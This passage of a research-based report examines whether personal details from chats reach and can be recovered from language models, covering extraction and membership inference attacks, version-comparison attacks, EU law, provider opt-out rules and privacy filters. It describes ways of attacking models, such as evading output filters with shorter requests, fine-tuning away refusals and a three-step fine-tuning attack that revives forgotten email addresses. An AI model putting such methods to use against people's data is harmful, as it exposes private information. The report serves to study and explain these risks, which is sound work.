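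How much an attack recovers also seems to depend on the type of model and the language, though the evidence is thinner. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) attacked a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. After the model was fine-tuned on Enron emails, the attack recovered 6.33% of email addresses using the most effective arrangement of known text, compared with 0.11% from emails outside the training data. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical sentences and, with five-word prompts, extracted over 8,000 different passages in Italian but fewer than 1,000 in English. They started from a different model for each language, so the language itself may not explain the gap. Still, resistance to extraction in English is weak evidence that somebody who chats in Italian is protected.

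### Membership inference and its unfair tests

Researchers usually measure membership inference attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Several early attacks on LLMs had a reported AUC of around 0.8. Many of these tests compared articles from before a model's training cutoff, which served as the training records, with articles published later. But the later articles mention later events, so an attack could separate the two groups by date, which would reveal nothing about the model. When researchers drew both groups at random from the same source, most attacks barely beat guessing. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), this is partly because large models train on each text only a few times,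 among a great many others, so any one text has little effect.

The attacks might also have failed because they were weak. The strongest known methods train many reference models, some with the record and some without it, to learn how much difference it makes. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters to try one of these methods, called LiRA. In outline, it compares two likelihoods:

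Λ = p(the model's loss on the record | the record was in training) / p(the same loss | it was not).

A ratio above 1 suggests that the model trained on the record. When each attack used 128 reference models and the model had trained on each text once, as is typical, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. When Hayes and colleagues trained a smaller model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

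Hubble allows a fair test of the attacks that need less compute because the researchers chose at random which texts to insert. The table gives the best AUC among four attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | Invented biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.813 |
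| 64 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

For a text that appeared once, the attacks did only slightly better than chance. Here too, an average can hide people at high risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but could determine almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used in training. These patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. The audit didn't involve language models, but it is a good reason to ask for results on the worst-affected people as well as the average.

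Most membership attacks require the attacker to have the record already, and anyone who has the user's message knows her diagnosis. A more worrying version compares several possible endings to a record. If her manager suspects an illness, he could check whether a model gives "multiple sclerosis" a higher probability than "epilepsy" after her name and job. Hubble's tests include attacks like this. Such attacks need the model's word probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

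### What a failed attack proves

A failed extraction shows that one method, with one budget, didn't recover the text. If 1,000 samples from a prompt contain no match, then q, the probability that a sample from that prompt contains the text, is probably below about 0.3%. Another prompt could have a much higher q, as Nasr and colleagues found when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word.

Weights can hold a trace of a record even when extraction fails. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA was right about 713 of the 1,000 records it most confidently labelled as training data. None was realistically extractable, since even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

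The gap between what a model has memorized and what sampling can extract can be far larger. Using a newer book by the same author for comparison, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages had a probability near 10⁻²¹ of appearing on each attempt. At a thousand attempts per second, an attacker would need almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage. Sampling won't recover that text in practice, but a better prompt or further training might.

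Refusals and output filters lower the chance that an ordinary user will stumble on somebody's private information, but they change only the product's output, not the weights. Ahmed and colleagues got past output filters partly by asking for shorter pieces of text. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), an earlier study built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, but the model still revealed memorized information when prompts asked for a slightly different style.

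Customers can sometimes remove refusals by fine-tuning the model. Cooper recounts that researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to weaken ChatGPT's training as an assistant, and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) also cites evidence that access to fine-tuning can increase the leakage of personal details from earlier training. Someone who steals the weights can bypass the product's filters entirely.

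### Whether weights contain personal data in law

European regulators have had to decide whether a model trained on personal data is personal data. If it is, the user may have a right to have her diagnosis erased from the model as well as from her chat history.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that LLMs do not store personal data. It said the weights hold only numerical relationships between fragments of words and lack the link to an individual that the law requires for data to count as personal. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The authority still held that companies must follow the law when they train on personal data.

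The extraction evidence makes the Hamburg view hard to accept as a general rule. When a model without web access writes out a long, unique passage that was not in its input, the passage can only have come from the weights. Lemley and Cooper add that memorized text is in the model even if nobody observes it. The Hamburg view fits most training text much better than it fits the Enron addresses.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a company can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

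This test depends on whether text can be extracted rather than whether it was memorized, so a model might still count as anonymous if its probability of producing a memorized text is 10⁻²¹. The opinion gives no numerical limit, but it treats resistance to known attacks as relevant evidence. A company that has tested only short prompts through its own filters would therefore have a weak case for anonymity. Publishing the weights would weaken that case further, because attackers could then use methods that a chat window doesn't allow.

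Later decisions have been mixed. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for every holder. It depends on whether the holder could reasonably identify the people. That November, the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to EU data protection law. This approach could help a provider argue that a stray sentence about an unnamed patient isn't personal data in the provider's hands, even if the patient's manager would recognize her.

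In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a copyright case about song lyrics, a German court reached a conclusion closer to the technical evidence. As Ahmed and colleagues describe the ruling, both the lyrics a model outputs and the lyrics memorized in its weights can be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. Copyright doesn't depend on whether information identifies a person, so the ruling doesn't settle the user's rights, but the court did reject the idea that weights are just statistics and can't contain a copy of anything.

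## How conversations and ratings enter later models

An attack on a model's weights can recover the user's diagnosis only if the provider trained on her email chat. Providers publish rules about which chats they may train on but reveal much less about what they do with those chats afterward.

### Who has to opt out

People with personal accounts usually have to opt out of training, while businesses have to opt in. The table combines the current rules from several help pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

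| Account | Does training start switched on? | What may enter training anyway if it is off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Rated conversations; sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | No | Data the organisation agrees to share |
| OpenAI API | No | Data and feedback the account owner agrees to share |
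| Claude Free, Pro and Max | New users choose at sign-up | Rated conversations; conversations that safety systems flag |
| Claude for Work and Anthropic's API | No | Rated conversations |

Google also trains on conversations with Gemini and lets users change some settings, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Meta's promise not to train on Llama API prompts applies to developers, so it doesn't protect people who chat with Meta's own assistant.

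Until it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had switched that on. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, which is more informative because a user who accepts the terms without touching the setting now allows training.

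The same update extended how long Anthropic stores chats from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. The new terms apply to new chats and to old chats that a user resumes. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use it in future training.

### What a rating submits

Suppose the user has opted out, likes the softened email and clicks thumbs-up. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may then train on the entire conversation, including the sentence about her doctor, even though she rated only one answer. Anthropic may also train on the whole conversation, which it stores for up to five years.

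Employees can also submit conversations by rating them, unless the organisation's owner disables the buttons, according to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI's API is stricter because the thumbs-down button in its testing tool appears only after the account owner enables sharing. If the person clicks it and agrees to share, OpenAI receives the conversation up to that point, with any uploaded files.

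When the model-improvement setting is on, OpenAI may train on saved memories as well as chats, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*. If the user deletes the email chat but overlooks a saved memory of her diagnosis, that memory may still be eligible for training. Switching memory off doesn't switch training off, because the two settings are separate.

Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude are not used for this training, but a saved temporary chat becomes an ordinary one and follows the account's settings. Anthropic also excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation.

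### Whether opting out reaches old chats

OpenAI promises not to train on conversations a user has after opting out, but it makes no such promise about earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic also stops using the user's previously stored chats in future training runs. But those chats remain in any run that has already started and in every model already trained.

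A user who opts out in June can't undo what a model learned from her March chat. To remove it, the provider would have to retrain the model without the chat or use some form of unlearning.

### From an eligible chat to a training example

OpenAI and Anthropic describe parts of the process that follows. Put together, it has roughly five steps, though the order may vary.

1. **Selection.** Neither company's user documentation explains what share of eligible chats it trains on or how it picks them. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford, told ABC News that there is "very little transparency" about what companies do with this data, including how they clean it.
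2. **Separation from the account.** Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes removing the link between a chat and the user's ID, such as her email address. OpenAI (2025) describes a similar step. This doesn't remove the name she signs at the bottom of the email.
3. **Filtering.** Both companies use software to remove or mask personal details in the text. Anything the software doesn't recognize stays in.
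4. **Labelling.** People or models judge the answers. OpenAI allows authorised staff to view chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and logs their access. It doesn't publish how many chats they read, or whether they read them before or after filtering.
5. **Training.** A chat can become an example for the model to imitate, part of a comparison between answers, or a prompt for practice. Users can't find out which of these happened to their chat.

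### What filters catch

OpenAI has published error rates for one filter, Privacy Filter, a small model it released in April 2026. The model marks eight kinds of identifier: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The published error rates are for the public version. OpenAI uses a version with further training in its own privacy work, and that version may make fewer errors.

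On a large benchmark of invented text, the filter found 98% of the tokens in identifiers, according to OpenAI (2026). On invented medical consultations and legal questions, it found only 79.5%. Some of that gap comes from unusual account numbers in the second dataset. Training the filter on a tenth of that dataset raised the figure to 96%.

The gap between the two rates widens when a chat contains several identifying tokens. If a chat contains k such tokens and the filter catches each one independently with probability r, the chance that it catches all of them is rᵏ. For ten tokens, that is about 82% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a guide.

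The filter's detection rate also depended on context and language. When a sentence included a label before the identifying detail, the filter found 95.6% of identifying tokens in English but 71.5% in Turkish. It found only 31.8% when a phone number appeared with no explanation.

Even if this filter worked perfectly, it would leave the diagnosis in place, because none of its eight categories covers illness. OpenAI designed it to preserve context that isn't strongly tied to a person, and warns against treating it as an anonymization tool. Keeping such context makes sense when training a model to write tactfully about illness, but the remaining text can still identify someone.

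Details narrow down the possibilities quickly. The expected number of people who fit a description is roughly

N · f₁ · f₂ · f₃,

where N is the size of the population and each f is the share that fits one detail, assuming the details are unrelated. To take made-up numbers, imagine a city of 500,000 adults where 1 in 200 works in the user's industry, 1 in 50 of those has her job, and 1 in 500 has multiple sclerosis. The expected number is 0.1, so the description probably fits nobody else.

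Filtering also has to happen before training. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of cybersecurity records without removing sensitive details. They then simulated an attacker who had only a redacted copy of the records and prompted the models with the remaining text. The models revealed 12% to 22% of the sensitive items, depending on the type, including about 13% of email addresses. These rates are probably higher than they would be for a commercial chatbot, because the models were trained on the data 14 times and some items, such as common port numbers, are easy to guess.

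### Why the form of training matters

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers. Let x be the conversation so far and y the answer, with tokens y₁ to y_T. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over the tokens of y.

In this common version, the sum covers only the answer. The user's message affects the calculation, but the model is not directly trained to predict it.

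Ratings can also enter through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to give higher scores to answers that people prefer. The chat model then writes new answers to prompts and learns from their scores. It is never trained on the answers that people rated, so very little of their text can reach the chat model. Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the chat model on the preferred and rejected answers themselves.

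*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared these routes using 6,554 invented Python programs, some with file paths that looked private, such as a folder with a person's name. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced it with at most about 10% of the characters changed and a model that hadn't trained on it didn't reproduce it that closely.

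| How the data entered training | Models | Programs without private paths: share memorized | Private-looking paths: share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 2B and 7B | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward-model result is the most convincing, because memorization stayed minimal when Pappu and colleagues tried larger models and ordinary English conversations. The evidence against direct preference learning is weaker, because it comes from different models, which reproduced almost none of the private-looking paths.

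The model also memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts it was trained on during reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them. But reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model has already memorized. Of 319 programs that one model had memorized during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorized afterwards. Using a chat to train a reward model is safer than fine-tuning on it, but this protects the chat little if the provider does both.

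### When a fine-tuned model memorizes a secret

In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI published *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study that closely resembles the user's email chat. They fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails and put a four-digit code in some of the training examples as a canary. In those examples, the rewritten email always included the code. The rough email also included it in some runs, but had only a placeholder in others.

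Afterwards they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model thought each one was. They measured exposure, which is

log₂(10,000) − log₂(r),

where r is the rank of the correct code. Exposure reaches its maximum of 13.29 when the correct code comes first, and guessing gives a median of about 1.

Models barely memorized codes that they could copy from the rough email, apparently because copying let them produce the code without storing it. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on 10,003 bank customer queries, including canaries. Median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 appearances if the query showed the code, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances if the code appeared only in the answer.

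This is fairly good news for a user whose assistant repeats a fact she has just typed, such as her diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. But a filter could recreate the riskier condition by masking the diagnosis in her message and missing it in the answer. Memory could do the same if the assistant mentions her diagnosis because of a stored note and the provider keeps the answer for training without the note. In both cases, the model would have to learn a fact that its input doesn't contain. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose whether training examples include inserted memories.

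A model can retain some information about a code that appears only once in its training data. In a test with an image-reading model, canary codes that appeared once, and only in the answer, had a median exposure of 4.11, which ranks the correct code around 1,160th out of 20,000 candidates. Adding other canaries that appeared more often raised their median exposure to 6.99, or about 160th. An attacker couldn't simply read off the code at either rank, but the increase shows that one person's risk can depend on what else is in the training data.

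Timing had no consistent effect. Canaries seen late in training left stronger traces than early ones when the learning rate (how much each example changes the weights) stayed constant, but weaker traces when the rate fell during training, as it often does.

The study doesn't estimate how likely it is that someone could extract a real user's diagnosis. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that facts about a person may not behave like random codes. They also put the code in the assistant's answer every time, so their experiments don't cover a diagnosis that the user mentions but the assistant doesn't repeat.

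### Recovering post-training data from open models

Chat products use special tokens to mark the start of a user's turn, which usually first appear in a model's training during post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only these tokens and let them continue. The models often generated a user's question and answered it, and some of the results closely matched their post-training data.

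The main test compared a million samples from OLMo 2 13B with the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples, which its developers had published. Comparing meaning, using embeddings, revealed at least ten times as much memorization as comparing spelling, which revealed almost none. In one case, the model reproduced a maths question with different multiple-choice options. The two versions scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but 0.699 for similarity of spelling.

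The privacy risk from these near-matches is harder to judge. A paraphrase that links a named person to her illness would harm her as much as an exact quotation. But a familiar kind of maths question can resemble a training example without revealing anything specific to it, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure how much private information would leak.

More surprisingly, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B reproduced some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word, although that training rewarded good answers and not repetition of the questions. For some questions, the probability of reproduction rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it. At that probability, an attacker would still need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the question. This is compatible with the low rate that Pappu and colleagues found, because they tried each prompt only once.

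The attack requires control over the special tokens, which users of open models have but users of ChatGPT and Claude normally don't. Barbero and colleagues think a user might be able to imitate the tokens in a closed product, but they didn't test this.

Extracted data can also pass into other models. In one experiment, a smaller OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 generated examples performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data. OpenAI increasingly uses its own models to generate training data for later ones. If an early model memorized something from a user's chat, the data it generates could pass that information to a later model even after the user had opted out. The experiment used public instruction and maths data, so it shows that this route is possible but not that it has exposed anyone's chat.

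### How far to trust "we do not train on your data"

A provider's promise not to train on conversations is most credible for business accounts. It applies to them by default, large customers can write it into contracts, and a provider that broke it would risk losing those customers. Zero data retention strengthens the promise, because the provider can't later train on text it didn't keep. Individual users have less bargaining power and face more exceptions.

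Results from Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a customer who checks the promise by typing canaries (unique codes) into chats and looking for them in later models could easily be falsely reassured. A code that the assistant merely copies from the prompt may leave almost no trace, even if the provider trained on the chat many times. Asking the assistant to invent a code for a fictional person would probably work better, because the code would then appear first in the answer. Even then, failing to find the code wouldn't prove much, because the provider might have trained on other chats from the same account.

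An auditor inside the company could do better by comparing the training data with the permissions users gave. To allow this, the company must keep a record of permission with each chat after separating the chat from the user's account. A random label could carry this information without naming the user.

When a Claude user switches training off, Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to train its internal safety models. The opt-out also doesn't cover storage, human review or memory.

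The opt-out setting applies to an account, so it doesn't cover what other people type about the account holder. A user with multiple sclerosis might opt out everywhere and never rate an answer. But if she tells a friend about her illness and the friend asks ChatGPT how to support her, whether OpenAI may train on that chat depends on the friend's settings.

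## What changes when a model is updated again and again

A provider can train on conversations once, before a major release, or keep training on them while people use the product. The second approach is a form of continual learning, which means repeatedly changing a system after release with data from its use. If the user's email chat enters one of these updates, an outsider may be able to compare the model versions before and after that update. Later updates can make her diagnosis easier or harder to recover.

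### Four designs

| Design | What changes | Who shares the change | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent retraining | The weights of one model | Every user | Commercial, including a programming tool |
| Personal weights | A separate set of weights for each user or customer | Nobody else, if access controls work | Fine-tuned models for businesses |
| Test-time training | Some of the weights, while the model reads | Depends on when the system resets them | Mostly research |
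| Shared lessons | Text stored outside a frozen model | Everyone connected to the store | Commercial, in business agents |

Frequent retraining suits tools whose users react quickly. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, the company behind Cursor said it trained this model on whether people accepted its suggestions and released new versions throughout the day. Machine learning platforms from Amazon, Microsoft and Google already supported automatic retraining on new data in 2022, according to that year's *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* by Jagielski, Wu and colleagues.

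IBM uses shared lessons in its assistant CUGA and in watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for business assistants. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software writes one to three short lessons after each task, merges similar ones and gives them to agents on later tasks. The paper compares this process to "dreaming", a preview feature that consolidates the memory of agents running on Anthropic's platform.

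The clearest commercial example of private weights is fine-tuning for business customers. By contrast, ChatGPT and Claude remember individual users through stored text.

### Comparing two versions

An attacker who has the versions of a model from before and after an update can subtract one's predictions from the other's to cancel out much of the general knowledge they share. With only one version, the attacker has to work out which predictions come from a private record and which come from general knowledge.

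Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, turned this idea into a score. Let M be the old version, M′ the new one, and t₁ to t_n the tokens of a phrase. The differential score is

DS = Σ [M′(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1}) − M(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1})], summed over the tokens of the phrase.

Each term is the rise in the probability of one token, given the tokens before it. Suppose an attacker gives both versions of the model the user's name followed by "was diagnosed with". The table uses invented probabilities, and each cell gives one probability for the first word and one for the second.

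| Continuation | Old version | New version | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "breast cancer" | 0.20, 0.97 | 0.19, 0.97 | −0.01 |
| "multiple sclerosis" | 0.01, 0.90 | 0.09, 0.95 | 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 |

The new version alone still assigns a higher probability to breast cancer, about 18% against 9% for multiple sclerosis. Comparing the old and new versions puts multiple sclerosis first because its probability rose. A relative version of the score divides each change by the old probability, giving about 8.06 for multiple sclerosis and −0.05 for breast cancer. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found the relative score less sensitive to random differences between training runs.

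The attacker can find the phrase without guessing it in advance by starting with single words, keeping those with the highest scores, extending each by another word, and repeating. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it after adding 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Given only the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. That phrase appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search that used only the updated model didn't find it among the top 10,000 results.

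Rarer phrases needed longer prompts. "Iraq with an elected government" appeared twice, and the attacker had to supply its first three words before it reached the top five. The experiments didn't test private sentences that appear only once, and the models were tiny by current standards. The main attack also needs both versions' probabilities for every possible next token. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these, but anyone with two releases of an open model can calculate them, as can anyone with a company's fine-tuned model and the public model it started from.

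Mixing the private text with more harmless data was not a reliable defence. When the researchers retrained from scratch, one canary's score stayed at about 3.03 however much of the other data was new. A better defence was to keep training on other data and release only the final version, which reduced the score of the same canary from 3.27 to 0.26. Showing outsiders only the few most likely next tokens also helped. (Differential privacy, which the next section covers, can limit what any comparison reveals.)

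Deleting data can also expose it. If a provider retrains a model without a user's chat, someone with both versions can compare them, and the phrases whose probabilities fall most are clues to what the user asked the provider to remove. Other people may still have the old version on their computers.

### Which update contained a record

Comparing versions of a model helps membership inference for a similar reason. If 100 employees earn an average of $50,000 and the average rises to $50,500 when one person joins, someone who knows both averages can work out that the newcomer earns $100,500, but could not do so from either average alone.

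Jagielski, Wu and colleagues applied this reasoning to models that companies update repeatedly. The attacker compares the model's loss on a record before an update (ℓ₀) with its loss afterwards (ℓ₁), using either the difference ℓ₀ − ℓ₁ or the ratio ℓ₁ / ℓ₀. If the loss fell unusually far, the attacker guesses that the update included the record.

On a classifier of clothing images, an attack that compared versions of the model was right 79% of the time when the update contained ten images. The best attack on the updated model alone was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On film reviews, comparing versions raised accuracy from chance to 63%.

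A series of updates can also reveal when a record arrived. After eight updates to another image classifier, the attacker could correctly tell 38.1% of the time whether an image had been used and, if so, in which update, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues note that this date could be sensitive in a medical dataset because it may show when somebody became ill. Tracing the user's chat to a spring update would suggest when she received her diagnosis.

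These were small classifiers, so we can infer little from the percentages about a chatbot that learns from millions of conversations. The effect of update size is more likely to hold for chatbots. The attack's accuracy on the clothing images fell from 79% to 70% when the update grew from 10 images to 320, because each record was mixed with more others. A firm that retrains its assistant every week on one department's chats would therefore expose each employee more than a provider that trains on chats from all over the world. The attack also worked better when the new data differed sharply from the old.

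### How later training can hide old data

Each update also increases the time since older data was last used. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) studied whether this protects people. They count an example as forgotten, at level α after k steps (adjustments of the weights), if a given attack succeeds at most a share α of the time once k steps have passed since the example was last used. Whether an example counts as forgotten therefore depends on the attack.

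Researchers planted canaries (made-up secrets) in the training data of a speech recognition model, repeated each one 20 times, and then removed them. Exposure measures how highly a model ranks the correct secret. Over the next 10,000 training steps, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. In a small language model, exposure fell from 2 to the guessing level of 1 within 10,000 steps.

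This fits the Hubble results on text that appears only early in training. But repeated and unusual examples faded more slowly, and the examples used last in training were the most exposed. If a provider releases a model right after training it on recent chats, those chats have had no time to fade.

Forgetting also depended on the attacker not knowing all the training data and its exact order. Someone who knows both can rerun the training with and without a record and see which result matches the released model. In a test on a small image classifier, this attacker was still right 97% of the time after 95 more passes through the data. Only the provider is likely to have that information, so forgetting protects people much better from outsiders than from the provider.

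In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Hedderich (2026) found that the Pythia family of open models forgets repeated passages because other training data pushes the weights in conflicting directions. This conflict also explains why those passages must be repeated so many times to be memorized. But a model may become better at memorizing new text as its training continues. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted new sequences at different stages of training and found that later versions of the model were more likely to memorize them word for word.

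### How later training can bring data back

Providers can't rely on a model forgetting personal information, because later training sometimes reverses the forgetting. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted, each only once (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025). They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and tried to extract addresses from each copy with 25,000 random prompts.

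Some addresses appeared soon after the model trained on them, disappeared, and then came back. Others weren't extractable at first but became so later, without the model seeing them again. This second pattern, called assisted memorization, accounted for up to a third of the memorization observed.

When an address became extractable, it was usually because the model had since trained on similar text, such as other addresses with the same first name. To test this explanation, Borkar and colleagues took 177 addresses that had become extractable this way, removed overlapping text from the later training data, and trained the model again. Only 10 were still extractable.

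A provider that tests a new model only for data from the latest update would miss such cases. One person's choice to add or remove their data can also affect other people's risk. In these experiments, adding personal information increased memorization of other people's information by as much as 7.5 times, and removing some people's information led the model to memorize other people's.

Li, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Sleeping Secrets* that an attacker can deliberately bring data back without having any real private records. They trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text until direct questions recovered fewer of the addresses. The attack on the resulting models has three steps.

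1. Ask the model for people's email addresses and collect its answers, right or wrong.
2. Keep the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. Fine-tune the model on those 50 answers, then ask for the target addresses again.

The researchers tested 100 target addresses on six models with roughly 0.1 to 4 billion parameters. Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, with the largest gain on GPT-2 Medium, from 42% to 63%. The attack worked even when the fine-tuning used only the names of people outside the original training data. In that version, recovery on GPT-2 Medium rose to 57.3%, although none of the model's generated answers contained a target address.

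The most convincing evidence is a control in which Li, Chen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets. That model produced 13% of the addresses both before and after fine-tuning, presumably because some work addresses are easy to guess from a name. The fine-tuning therefore made information from earlier training easier to reach, rather than just teaching models to guess better.

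In *Sleeping Secrets*, direct questions recovered 42% of the addresses from GPT-2 Medium before the attack, so many of the secrets were not dormant, as the title may suggest. Recovery also fell sharply when the researchers paired names with random strings, which have no pattern to exploit. A diagnosis is more like a random pairing, since nobody can infer multiple sclerosis from a person's name. The attack also requires access to token probabilities and fine-tuning. The study is good evidence that a failed extraction attempt doesn't show that all later versions of a model are safe, but weak evidence that this method would recover the user's diagnosis.

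### Weights for one person

A provider could avoid mixing people's data by giving each user her own weights. Storing a full copy of a large model for everyone would be expensive, so the practical choice is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the system replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA,

where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together contain 65,536.

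The user's assistant runs on the shared weights plus her own adapter, while her manager's runs on the same shared weights plus his. If training on her chats changes only her adapter, the diagnosis she mentioned in them can't reach his assistant through the weights. This assurance comes from the architecture, but it holds only while the software loads the right adapter for each person and keeps everyone else from accessing hers. Isolation therefore depends on access control, with the same limits as for an ordinary memory store.

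A stolen adapter may be especially revealing. If the shared model is public, the thief can run it with and without Δ_u and compare the outputs, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did with models before and after an update. Here the two versions differ only by training on one person's data. The user also can't inspect the adapter to see what information it contains.

Deleting everything the adapter learned can be as simple as deleting its file and backups, which is an advantage over shared weights. But that isn't enough if the provider has merged the adapter into another model or trained a later model on its answers. The provider might also keep the original chats so that it can train a new adapter when it replaces θ. Deleting one fact while keeping the rest is harder, and would normally mean retraining the adapter without the relevant chats.

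### Models that learn while they read

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights as it processes text, usually to get better at predicting what follows. Neural memory designs compress the text the model has processed into an internal state that keeps changing. Both invalidate the first step of the frozen-weights argument, because the conversation changes the model during inference.

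The privacy consequences depend mainly on how long the changes to the weights last and who receives them. If the system resets the weights when the email chat ends, they work much like a temporary cache. If it saves them for the user's next chat, they become personal weights. If it saves them for everybody, the user is contributing to a shared model without a separate training run.

Claims that such systems remember their users often go beyond the evidence. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory. Most showed that a model predicted nearby text better, handled long documents better or stored information in its weights. These results are useful, but they don't show that a model can correctly use a fact it was given once after it loses access to the original chat.

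The researchers tested the difference with made-up access codes. They gave a sentence containing a code to three sizes of Qwen3, an open model. They then updated an adapter once on that sentence and removed the sentence from the context. The correct answer became more likely on all three models. But when asked for the codes, the models produced none of them in 48 attempts, which included reworded and delayed questions.

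A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall on direct questions to 72.9%, but the model then passed only 9.7% of checks on unrelated behaviour, down from 97.9%. In an easy test of ordinary text retrieval, the same model answered all 48 questions correctly. This difference may help explain why commercial assistants store memories as text.

Zero recall is good evidence that the update didn't create a useful memory, but it doesn't show that the update is private. The codes became more likely even though the model never wrote them, and an attacker who compares two versions of a model looks for that kind of increase. An assistant could therefore fail to recall the user's diagnosis and still leak a trace of it to someone with access to its weights.

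### Lessons shared between people

A shared store of lessons passes text between agents without changing the model's weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested one such store, Spark, in *Learning on the Job*. Spark is made by their employer, The Memory Company. Every agent connected to the same memory can access each lesson, regardless of user or model.

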